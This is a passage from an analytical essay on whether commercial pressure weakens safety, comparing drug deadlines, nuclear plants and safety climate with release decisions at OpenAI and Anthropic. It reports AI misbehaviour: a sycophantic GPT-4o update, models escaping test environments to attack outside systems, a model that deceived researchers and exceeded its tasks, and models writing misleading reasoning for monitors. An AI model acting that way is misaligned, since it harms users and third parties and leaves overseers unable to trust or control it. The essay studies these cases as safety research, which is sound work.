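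The most plausible rival explanation is that difficult applications take longest and so pile up at the deadline. In that case the drugs were riskier from the start, and the deadline did not add to the risk. Either way, last-minute approvals deserve a closer look. The public officials under pressure had no share in the profits, so deadlines can matter even without a financial incentive.

### Nuclear plants run for profit

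The best evidence against a general link between profit and danger comes from nuclear power. Around 2000, public utilities sold about half of US commercial reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices based on their costs, while the new owners sold electricity at market prices and kept the profit. Some policymakers feared that these companies would neglect safety.

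Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change over the same period at those that were not. This removes the effect of any national trend, such as a new safety rule that applied to every plant. The sold reactors had fewer fires, unplanned power changes and serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and lower radiation exposure among staff. The estimates of these improvements were imprecise because such events are rare, but nothing suggested that safety had worsened. The sold reactors also ran for more of the year, so there was more time for something to go wrong.

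The likely reason is that shutdowns cost owners a lot of money, because a nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run. Picker (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, reports that each extra hour of operation brought a typical plant about $120,000 in profit. At that rate, a two-week shutdown loses the owner about $40 million, and a repair that lowers the chance of such a shutdown by two percentage points is worth $800,000. A utility that could recover its costs from customers had less reason to prevent shutdowns.

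In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai disputed the size of the improvement. After correcting what they saw as problems in the data and method, they found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008, or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman answered their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). The disagreement is over whether safety improved or stayed about the same. Either result counts against the prediction that profit-seeking owners would make the plants more dangerous, although with such rare events a small decline in safety could have gone unnoticed.

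A more serious limit is that an unplanned shutdown, though a warning sign, also costs the owner money, so it is the kind of safety problem that a profit-seeking owner has most reason to prevent. A meltdown is different because, as Hausman points out, nobody can measure that risk directly, and the law limits how much an owner would have to pay for a catastrophe. Hausman also stresses that the incentive depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant, and expects that incentive to weaken at a plant that is about to close anyway.

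The quality of the regulator varies even within a strict system. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) reports that US nuclear plants far from a regional regulatory office tended to get less experienced inspectors. Doubling an inspector's experience raised staff scores in emergency training by only 0.3 percentage points.

### Can a questionnaire measure safety culture?

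These studies relate money or deadlines to harm, but none measures culture, so they leave out the beliefs that might connect the two. Psychologists have tried to measure this through safety climate, which is staff's shared perception of how much their organisation really values safety. A typical questionnaire asks whether managers act quickly on a reported hazard, or ignore safety problems when work falls behind.

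The best overall evidence comes from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) found that teams with a better safety climate had fewer accidents and injuries. The link was stronger for a team's average questionnaire answers than for one person's answers, which suggests that the questionnaire measures something the team shares and not just how cheerful each worker is.

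Injuries can also lower an organisation's safety climate score, because staff who have just seen a colleague hurt may decide that their managers do not care about safety. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) separated studies that measured the climate before the injuries from those that measured it afterwards. Past injuries predicted an organisation's climate score better than the score predicted later injuries. The score still had some predictive value, and its most reliable component was whether staff believed that management was committed to safety.

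A survey taken after an accident is weak evidence of what caused it. The Boeing survey of certification staff avoids this problem because it dates from 2016, before the first crash. But without the same survey at Airbus, nobody can tell whether 39% reporting undue pressure is unusual. Most of the pooled research also concerns everyday injuries such as falls and cuts, which are a poor guide to rare disasters. BP's refinery in Texas City had a good record on everyday injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005.

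### Which conditions matter, and do they apply to AI?

The effects are mostly modest. Large-sample studies that found harm reported 7% more airline accidents or 12% more injuries, much smaller increases than accident reports might lead readers to expect. A small average can hide a large effect in a few companies. These studies also mostly measure ordinary accidents, so they cannot rule out a stronger effect on catastrophes.

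Pressure did least harm where an unsafe act quickly cost money to the people who had chosen it. A nuclear operator loses millions of dollars a day while its plant is shut down, whereas the cost of a warehouse injury reaches the company later and indirectly. The same condition should apply to AI, because it concerns money rather than a particular technology. An AI company whose service crashes loses customers the same day, and Cruise's permits were worth far more than any of its fines. But a model that wrongly ranks a quiet caller as low priority may cost its maker nothing for years, and the cause may never be found. Companies whose AI products harm strangers when they fail therefore have incentives closer to a warehouse company's than to a nuclear operator's.

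Outsiders with the power to intervene, such as a nuclear regulator, a union or a government customer, also helped. California has similar power over robotaxis because it can revoke their permits. Few other AI products need a permit to operate, so the reassuring result from nuclear power does not transfer to them.

Being close to a target seems to affect safety more than being short of money or facing competition. The evidence comes from airlines near their profit goals, companies near their earnings forecasts and, less reliably, drugs near their review deadlines. The same probably applies to AI companies near a launch date or a funding round, since people behave much the same way near a target whatever they are making. Rose's finding on low profits applies less well to AI companies, because they can lose money for years while investors keep funding them. The number of months until a company's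 cash runs out would therefore be a better measure of pressure than its profit margin.

Nobody can yet repeat Rose's study on the companies that build the most capable models, because there are too few such companies and too few comparable accidents. Reliably detecting a 7.4% difference in accident rates between two equal groups would require roughly 2,700 accidents in each, and Rose had about 1,000 in total over 30 years. The study of drug deadlines is easier to copy, because a software company may release hundreds of updates a year and usually records the faults it finds in them. It could compare updates released in the last days before a promised date with the rest to learn whether it releases more faults when a deadline is near, without waiting for anyone to be hurt.

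## Release decisions at frontier AI companies

No frontier AI company has published the records needed for such a comparison. The available evidence on whether commercial pressure affects the release of general-purpose models comes from the companies' own documents, named employees (most of whom speak only after resigning), and press reports based on anonymous sources. A company chooses what to put in its documents, so its admissions are better evidence than its reassurances. Named employees stake their reputations on what they say, but they may have seen only one part of the company. Readers have to trust the reporter's judgement of who the anonymous sources are and what they could know.

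### Incentive or disagreement?

An employee who objects to a launch may just disagree with the managers about how likely a serious failure is. Suppose a launch is worth $50 million to a company, and a serious failure would do $1 billion of harm. Managers who put the chance of failure at 2% expect $20 million of harm and launch. A safety researcher who puts it at 10% expects $100 million and would wait. Neither side in this example has a bad incentive, and a better test might settle the disagreement.

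Now suppose the managers accept the researcher's 10% estimate, but the company would pay for only a tenth of the harm. Its expected cost is $10 million, so it launches anyway. The two launches look the same from outside. To tell them apart, we need to know how dangerous the managers thought each launch was, or find a decision that changed when the commercial stakes changed.

### GPT-4o in May 2024

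OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a new model for its chatbot ChatGPT, on 13 May 2024. In July the Washington Post, relying mostly on unnamed employees, reported that the company had squeezed its new tests for catastrophic risk into about a week to keep to the launch date, and had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. An unnamed member of the team responsible for the tests told the Post that this had not been the best way to do them.

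If the report is accurate, a deadline changed how OpenAI tested the model, which makes this a case of production pressure and not only a disagreement about risk. A longer test might not have changed the decision to launch. OpenAI later published an assessment that rated the model's catastrophic risks as medium at most, low enough for release under its own rules, and no catastrophe followed.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), resigned in the week of the launch. According to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024), he complained that safety had lost out to new products over the previous years. He soon joined Anthropic.

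Leike spoke under his own name and had seen the company's priorities from a senior position. He described a long disagreement with its leaders about those priorities, but did not identify a launch they had approved despite believing it was dangerous. His statement makes the anonymous reports about GPT-4o more plausible but does not confirm them.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI has given a much fuller account of a smaller launch, its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The company found that the update had made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the decision to launch it.

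The fault came from the way OpenAI refines its models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, the company scores them with several "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal may measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

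An invented example shows how easily the balance can tip. A user asks whether to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. The main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs have a weight of *w* and the main signal has the rest, training favours the candid answer as long as

0.2 × (1 − *w*) > 0.4 × *w*

which means as long as *w* is below one third. At a weight of a quarter, the model stays candid. But if another change to the training halves the main signal's preference for candour, from 0.2 to 0.1, the limit falls to one fifth, and the same weight of a quarter now produces flattery. Each change is harmless without the other.

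OpenAI believes that something similar happened with its update, which also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In Perrow's terms, this would be an unplanned interaction between parts that each passed their own tests.

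### Why OpenAI launched it

OpenAI checked the model in several ways before releasing it. Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally gave good results. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

OpenAI had testers talk to GPT-4o for a while and judge whether it behaved well, a step it informally called "vibe checks". Some testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Several worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet the launch process included no test for it. Nor did the process use OpenAI's research on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model.

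OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check on this fault in particular because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just added to the training. A model trained to win users' approval will probably do well in a test of that approval. The same weakness therefore affected both the training and the test, much as the cold affected both of Challenger's O-rings.

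Like Boisjoly, the testers had a correct worry they could not quantify, while the opposing data seemed precise.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, reposted on its user forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

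This was a fairly good result for a company that relies on iterative deployment, because OpenAI noticed the fault and reversed it in less than a week. But anyone who made an impulsive decision on the model's advice that weekend could not undo the decision so easily. OpenAI admitted that it had not focused on how many people were now using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

The decision meets the counterfactual test for an organisational cause because a rule that let testers' doubts delay a launch would have made the harm less likely with the same technology. The case is weaker evidence about incentives. OpenAI had a commercial reason to trust user approval, which helps to sell ChatGPT. But OpenAI mentions no deadline, revenue target or rival in its account, and nothing there suggests that anyone who approved the update believed it was harmful. The case looks most like the multitask model,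 with user ratings as the measurable work but no bonus attached.

### How the review changed

OpenAI promised several changes to its process.

| | In April 2025 | Promised afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | No test before launch | A test before launch |
| Deception and hallucination (invented facts) | Tests mostly tracked progress | Grounds for blocking a launch |
| Testers' impressions | Outweighed by good user data | Grounds for blocking, even if user data look good |
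| Trials | A/B test on a small group of users | Sometimes an earlier trial with volunteers as well |
| Minor updates | No announcement if OpenAI expected the effect to be subtle | An explanation of the changes and known limitations |

The promise about testers' impressions matters most because it shifts the burden of proof. Before, a tester had to show that a model with good metrics was bad. Under the new rule, a strong enough doubt can stop the launch until someone resolves it. However, OpenAI did not promise the testers a veto, so the same people still decide whether a doubt is strong enough. The written promise is also not evidence of how those people will behave when a delay is expensive. That evidence has to come from a later launch that somebody doubted, such as OpenAI's in September 2026.

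### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made a firmer promise than OpenAI. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks, dates from September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the first version defined capability levels and the protections each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

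In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with a third version. Anthropic (2026) said it had learned much about the policy's benefits and shortcomings and wanted to reinforce what had worked. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also commits Anthropic to a public "Frontier Safety Roadmap", with goals the company will grade itself on, and to regular risk reports, with provision for outside review.

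One of Anthropic's reasons, quoted in *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, was that its capability thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it expected. For example, a test might show that a model can answer hard questions about viruses, but not whether it would help a beginner make a weapon. A company that has promised to pause at a threshold then has to decide whether to stop for a danger it cannot confirm.

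The other reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while the rest carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Gan's model of a race gives this argument some support. But its conclusion also suits a company with products to sell, and any rival could make the same argument.

Anthropic's own words are documentary evidence that competition helped to change a safety rule. None of the other items from 2024 to 2026 links an incentive to a decision so directly. They are not evidence that Anthropic trained or released a particular model that the old rule would have stopped. The company may also have been right that a promise it could not sensibly keep was worth little, in which case competition had weakened the old policy well before the company rewrote it.

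The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions from September 2023 to May 2025, and five from February to July 2026. Frequent revision lets a company correct its mistakes, but it makes a breach harder to establish, because an outsider first has to find out which version applied at the time of the alleged breach.

### Test models on real networks

The old policy covered development as well as release, and in 2026 the companies' most serious known failures came during development. In July, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's models attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic then reviewed the records of more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three cases in which its models had entered outside systems.

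The immediate cause in Anthropic's cases was a configuration error. Its models were working in a test environment, run by an outside partner, that was supposed to be sealed but was connected to the internet. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, two affected companies had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case.

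Three cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. At that rate, someone who checked 10,000 runs would have about an 81% chance of finding none. A company can therefore run tests for a long time, see no problem and conclude that its environments are sealed. NASA drew the same weak inference from its 24 successful flights.

Checking whether a test environment is connected to the internet requires no new research, so the failure to check was an organisational cause. Better models would also have helped. In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

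The incidents show weak control of a dangerous activity, in Leveson's sense, because for a time nobody with the power to stop the models could see what the models were doing. They do not show that an incentive changed a decision. Neither company has disclosed anything to suggest that somebody skipped the check to save time, and careful people who set up thousands of tests also make such mistakes.

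The way the incidents became public counts in the companies' favour. Anthropic searched for cases that the victims did not know about, then told the victims and the public, whereas Cruise's staff waited for regulators to ask about the dragging. Anthropic had less to lose by disclosing than it would have had a month earlier, because OpenAI's incident was already known. In early August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models from both companies had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its routine evaluations, so a company that had kept quiet might soon have had to explain itself.

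Detection has become much faster. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced monitoring meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. On 20 September an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) got past the limits of its test environment and reached an outside chatbot service. The alarm went off within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI published an account of the incident on 25 September.

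### Two pauses and a cancelled launch

Both companies slowed training in the months after the incidents, so commercial pressure does not always prevail. OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It cited the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

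| Date in 2026 | What the company held back | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its newest models for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs, and launches already close |
| After the July disclosures | Anthropic: non-essential training, and changes to some training environments | Public products |
| 25 September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its newest models | ChatGPT and its service for developers |
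| 28 September | OpenAI: the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | GPT-6 Astra, launched earlier that month |

The August pause came at an awkward time for OpenAI. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI's revenue had grown by 18% in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some investors were disappointed that it was not catching up with Anthropic, whose revenue for the quarter was more than $11.5 billion. The new monitoring was also expensive, adding about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

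Pausing can serve a company's interests even when it is losing ground to a rival, although the simplest version of the incentive view predicts that such a company would not pause. After the Hugging Face incident, a second attack on an outside company could have lost OpenAI customers and led regulators to step in, so *L*, the company's own loss from a failure, had risen. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed an incident, as this explanation would predict, but managers would also have paused at that point if they had learned that the danger was greater than they thought.

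Some commentators quoted by 刘 were more suspicious, pointing out that outsiders cannot tell whether a company paused training for safety or is using safety as an excuse for a run that went badly. OpenAI's account includes enough detail, such as the times of the alarms and the two triggers for the August pause, to make the second explanation unlikely. But OpenAI wrote the account itself, and readers mostly had to trust it until the company agreed in November to admit outside assessors.

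OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because there is no report of the model harming anyone outside the company. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI had been releasing models quickly, with GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two more later that month, so the cancellation was a departure from its recent practice.

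Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI delayed the release in response to concerns from its researchers. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which customers want, but that had to be balanced against unauthorised behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI had gone ahead with a release despite testers' doubts because the user data was good. The new review process may partly explain the different decision this time, though the danger was also much easier to see.

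OpenAI had other reasons to look careful that week. It announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, when the whole industry was under pressure over the incidents. The delay was also short, and by mid-November OpenAI had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. The case shows that safety concerns can delay a launch by weeks, but not whether they could delay one by a year.

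A dispute about OpenAI's organisation bears on who can raise such concerns. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company had divided its preparedness team's work among existing teams while preparing to go public. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The two sides seem to agree on the arrangement but differ over what to call it. Hopkins would ask whether Jain can take a warning past the managers responsible for products, and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that she could in September.

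### Two resignations

Five days after that decision, David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic explaining why he had left OpenAI. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Few people outside the company's leadership are likely to have seen as many release decisions.

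Robinson criticises the method as much as the managers. OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", he wrote, but that approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) also quotes his warning that the failures are growing in scale as the systems become more capable. Even a small risk per launch adds up, which supports his argument. If each launch had a 2% chance of a serious failure, a company would have about a 22% chance of at least one in 12 launches. Halving the risk of each launch would not help much if the company launched twice as often, or if each failure did twice the damage.

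A safety staffer who quit OpenAI wrote that his colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", but that the company does not take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next". He proposes learning from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). As with aircraft carriers, those habits developed around a technology that changes far more slowly than AI does.

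OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was ensuring that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures address the complaint about safeguards but not the one about the pace of launches, which the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra addresses better.

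In his essay, Robinson says under his own name that production pressure reduced care, and he was well placed to see it. His example is OpenAI's failure to contain its models during testing. This supports the claim that the company was not careful enough, but it is weaker evidence that launch dates were the reason, because no launch was involved. He told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*), which is closer to Vaughan's explanation than to one based on pay or profit.

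Shortly before Robinson left, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted with three other safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Bot Mutiny found no reports connecting those departures to his resignation. Whatever the facts of those cases, researchers who see colleagues dismissed over information may become more hesitant to share concerns with outsiders. This is one reason so much of the remaining evidence is anonymous.

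According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September, warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The warning is about the overall danger and the companies' response to it, so it is little evidence of whether money or competition changed any particular decision.

Others at Anthropic shared Coxon's view of the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment work and has stayed, wrote the same month that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Of two employees who agree about the danger, one may resign because they think the company should not be building such systems, while the other may stay because they think the company would be more dangerous if they left. A resignation is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a company's decisions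 are.

### Anonymous fears in November

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe the companies' most powerful models can be safely released. More than two dozen sources described models far stronger than the public ones, which researchers had found difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

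Most of this is a disagreement about risk, and it fits the engineering view. According to the sources, one difficulty is that the strongest models show less of their reasoning, or write misleading reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them.

Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. In the first case, executives would know about the danger and go ahead anyway, whereas in the second they underestimate it. Both accusations are mostly predictions, since Mills describes no model that executives released after staff had told them it was unsafe.

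The more than two dozen people in the news story may not be typical of two companies with thousands of employees, because worried staff have more reason to call a reporter than contented ones. The companies did not dismiss the concerns. An OpenAI spokesperson said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for a recent model to improve security.

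Mills's report also contains evidence against the fear about profits, since both companies were holding back models that customers would presumably have paid for. But a company can benefit from a model without releasing it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI used an unreleased model on hundreds of other mathematical proofs. A model that can do this can also help to build its successor, so a company that withholds it gives up sales but keeps much of its advantage over rivals.

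Some insiders want to reserve future frontier models for internal use. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal evaluation. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A company that stops releasing its best models would also lose the one point at which it has to publish a safety report and let outsiders see what it has built. The decisions that matter would then be when to start a training run and what to connect a model to, and no launch would prompt outsiders to question them.

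Researchers may soon be able to test the employees' fear better than they could with more interviews. Anthropic is now a listed company, and OpenAI has been preparing to become one. Once analysts publish forecasts for both companies, researchers can adapt Caskey and Ozel's study of workplace injuries. They can check whether a company's model launches cluster at the end of quarters in which it is close to its target, and whether it withdraws or repairs those models more often than its others.

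## Would more safety engineers be enough?

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimates that the people who work on AI safety at the leading companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their combined workforce of more than 11,000. About 200 of them work at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. There is no agreed definition of a safety job, so the true share could be noticeably higher or lower, but safety staff are clearly a small minority.

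The benefit of hiring more safety engineers depends on the chance that somebody finds a dangerous fault in time (*p*) and the chance that the company acts on the finding (*a*). The company prevents the harm with probability *p* × *a*. If new staff raise *p* from 0.4 to 0.8, a company that acts on 90% of findings goes from preventing 36% of such harms to preventing 72%, while a company that acts on 10% goes from 4% to 8%. The second company would prevent far more harm by keeping its current staff and acting on 90% of their findings, which would take it from 4% to 36%.

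A shortage of engineers is the main limit on safety when managers act on nearly everything reported to them. A company's list of known faults gives a rough idea of whether this is the case. If staff fix most faults within weeks but customers keep finding new ones, the company needs more people looking for faults. If the list is full of old warnings, extra engineers will mostly add more warnings to it.

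### What the extra engineers would do

Much of the work is slow and needs people who understand both the software and the company. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts System Theoretic Process Analysis, which applies Nancy Leveson's ideas about control, to AI.

At the invented emergency-call company, an analyst using the method would start with the loss to avoid, a caller's death, and the hazard that leads to it, an urgent call low in the queue. The analyst would then diagram who controls what. The model ranks the calls, a dispatcher can move them, and the product manager decides when an update goes live. Next, the analyst would ask which of their actions, if taken, omitted or badly timed, would create the hazard. For example, the manager might release an update before anyone has replayed the old calls. Finally, the analyst would work out why that might happen. Perhaps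 the manager's bonus depends on the release date, or the manager never hears how the last update affected quiet callers.

An engineer who tested only the model might have found that the scores were wrong. This analysis would also have shown that one manager could skip the test, and its diagram would have shown who had the power to change that. Rismani and colleagues say one of the method's main benefits is that it lets people trace a harm to those who can prevent it.

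Researchers tried the method on a sepsis warning system for premature babies, an automated insulin pump and image generators that artists use for storyboards. For the insulin pump alone, the lead researcher met two specialists every month for eight months. Three case studies can show that the method fits AI systems, but not how many accidents it prevents.

Few product teams have time for a long hazard analysis. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people who build complex systems, advise on them or teach the subject. One had tried a new hazard analysis of their own design at a company, which liked the thinking behind it but could not fit it into the team's timetable. Another said the work is never done, because as soon as you finish reviewing a system you have to start again. Teams tracked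 hazards in spreadsheets that somebody had to update by hand. More staff and better tools would help with all of these problems.

Extra engineers can raise *a* as well as *p*. When OpenAI's testers doubted the flattering version of GPT-4o, they had only an impression, while the user data was good. A few more engineers, with time to build a proper test for flattery, would have given the launch meeting a measurement that supported the testers' doubts.

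Engineers can also reduce how much usefulness a company gives up by adopting a safe design, which gives managers less reason to refuse it. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats this loss of usefulness as one important predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible, but allows that it may not be most of the explanation. A measure that sacrifices almost no usefulness can still fail because it embarrasses somebody or because no department is responsible for it.

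### When safer systems get more use

Suppose engineers halve a robotaxi's accident rate, from 2 per million miles to 1. The company has been driving 1 million miles a year, but decides to drive 3 million because the software is safer. Accidents rise from 2 a year to 3 despite the lower rate.

The number of accidents is the accident rate multiplied by the mileage, so it rises whenever mileage grows by a larger factor than the rate falls. If the company had doubled its mileage instead of tripling it, accidents would have stayed at 2.

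Suppose safety engineers halve a robotaxi fleet's accident rate, from 2 to 1 per million miles, while the company expands from 1 million miles to 3 million. Accidents rise from 2 to 3, but the engineers deserve blame for the third only if their work caused the expansion. If the company was going to drive 3 million miles anyway, the old software would have had 6 accidents, and the engineers prevented half of them. The extra driving may also replace more dangerous driving. If human drivers have 4 accidents per million miles, and the robotaxis take over 2 million miles from them, total accidents over the 3 million miles fall from 10 to 3. Robotaxis are a more favourable case than general-purpose models, because a more capable general-purpose model often does things that nobody did before and so doesn't replace a more dangerous alternative.

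Economists call this behaviour risk compensation. A company can show it without any rivals, as a simple model demonstrates. Suppose a robotaxi company earns the same profit on every mile, but a single serious accident would close it and wipe out everything it had earned. With *r* serious accidents per million miles, the chance of driving *x* million miles without one is e^(−*rx*). The expected profit is therefore proportional to

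*x* × e^(−*rx*)

The slope of *x* × e^(−*rx*) is e^(−*rx*) × (1 − *rx*), which is zero when *x* = 1/*r*. At a rate of 2 serious accidents per million miles, the company does best by driving half a million miles, and at a rate of 1 by driving a million. In both cases *rx* equals 1 and the chance of a serious accident is 1 − 1/e, or 63%, because the company uses the whole safety improvement to drive more miles.

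Suppose passengers in the city want only 0.8 million miles of rides. At a rate of 1 serious accident per million miles, the company drives all 0.8 million and has a 55% chance of a serious accident. If engineers halve the rate again, the company can't add more miles, so the chance falls to 33%. Further safety work makes an accident less likely once demand, or something else besides safety, limits use.

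Competition strengthens the effect. In a 2022 working paper, Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled companies that compete to build a powerful and risky technology. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces an interactive version and explains how it works. In the model, each company faces a curve showing the best performance it can achieve at each level of safety. Better performance brings a bigger benefit if no disaster happens, and helps the company beat its rivals. A breakthrough in safety research lifts the curve, so a system with the same performance is safer. But a company can instead build a more powerful system and give up some of the added safety. If its rivals do that, a company that uses the whole improvement for safety will fall behind, so competition can cancel out the entire safety benefit.

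The outcome depends on how cautious the companies already were. The model has a performance boundary, beyond which further performance costs too much to be worth pursuing. Companies that care little about safety are already at this boundary, like the robotaxi company that has run out of passengers, so any safety improvement reduces the risk. Companies that had been holding back are short of the boundary, and a small safety improvement may just encourage them to pursue more performance. Only a large improvement is certain to reduce the risk in their case.

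In some versions of the model, a breakthrough makes the world more dangerous. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice, because it requires restrictive assumptions about the breakthrough and about how a company wins. Losing part of the breakthrough's safety benefit is a more realistic worry. Even that would not necessarily happen, since the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment did not adjust their choices to the level of risk.

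The model also assumes that everyone adopts the breakthrough. The essay *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, where "p(doom)" means the probability of an AI catastrophe, assumes that some companies won't. It argues that when researchers show that AI systems need another safeguard and no law requires it, cautious companies add it and slow down, while reckless ones carry on. Investors then favour the reckless companies, whose stronger systems also help them build the next generation faster, and eventually one of them leads the industry.

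This argument applies to research that adds a requirement, such as a longer series of tests. It applies much less to research that makes an existing safeguard quicker or easier to use, because that speeds up the cautious companies. The essay concedes that its weakest premise may be that caution slows a company down. Its example of a cautious company is Anthropic, which lost business with federal contractors after the US government designated it a supply chain risk. Yet Anthropic's revenue was well ahead of OpenAI's by summer 2026.

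A race between AI companies can stay dangerous even if every company does more safety work. In Gan's scenario, a fivefold increase in the share of computing power used for safety removed less than a third of the risk.

### Who listens to safety staff?

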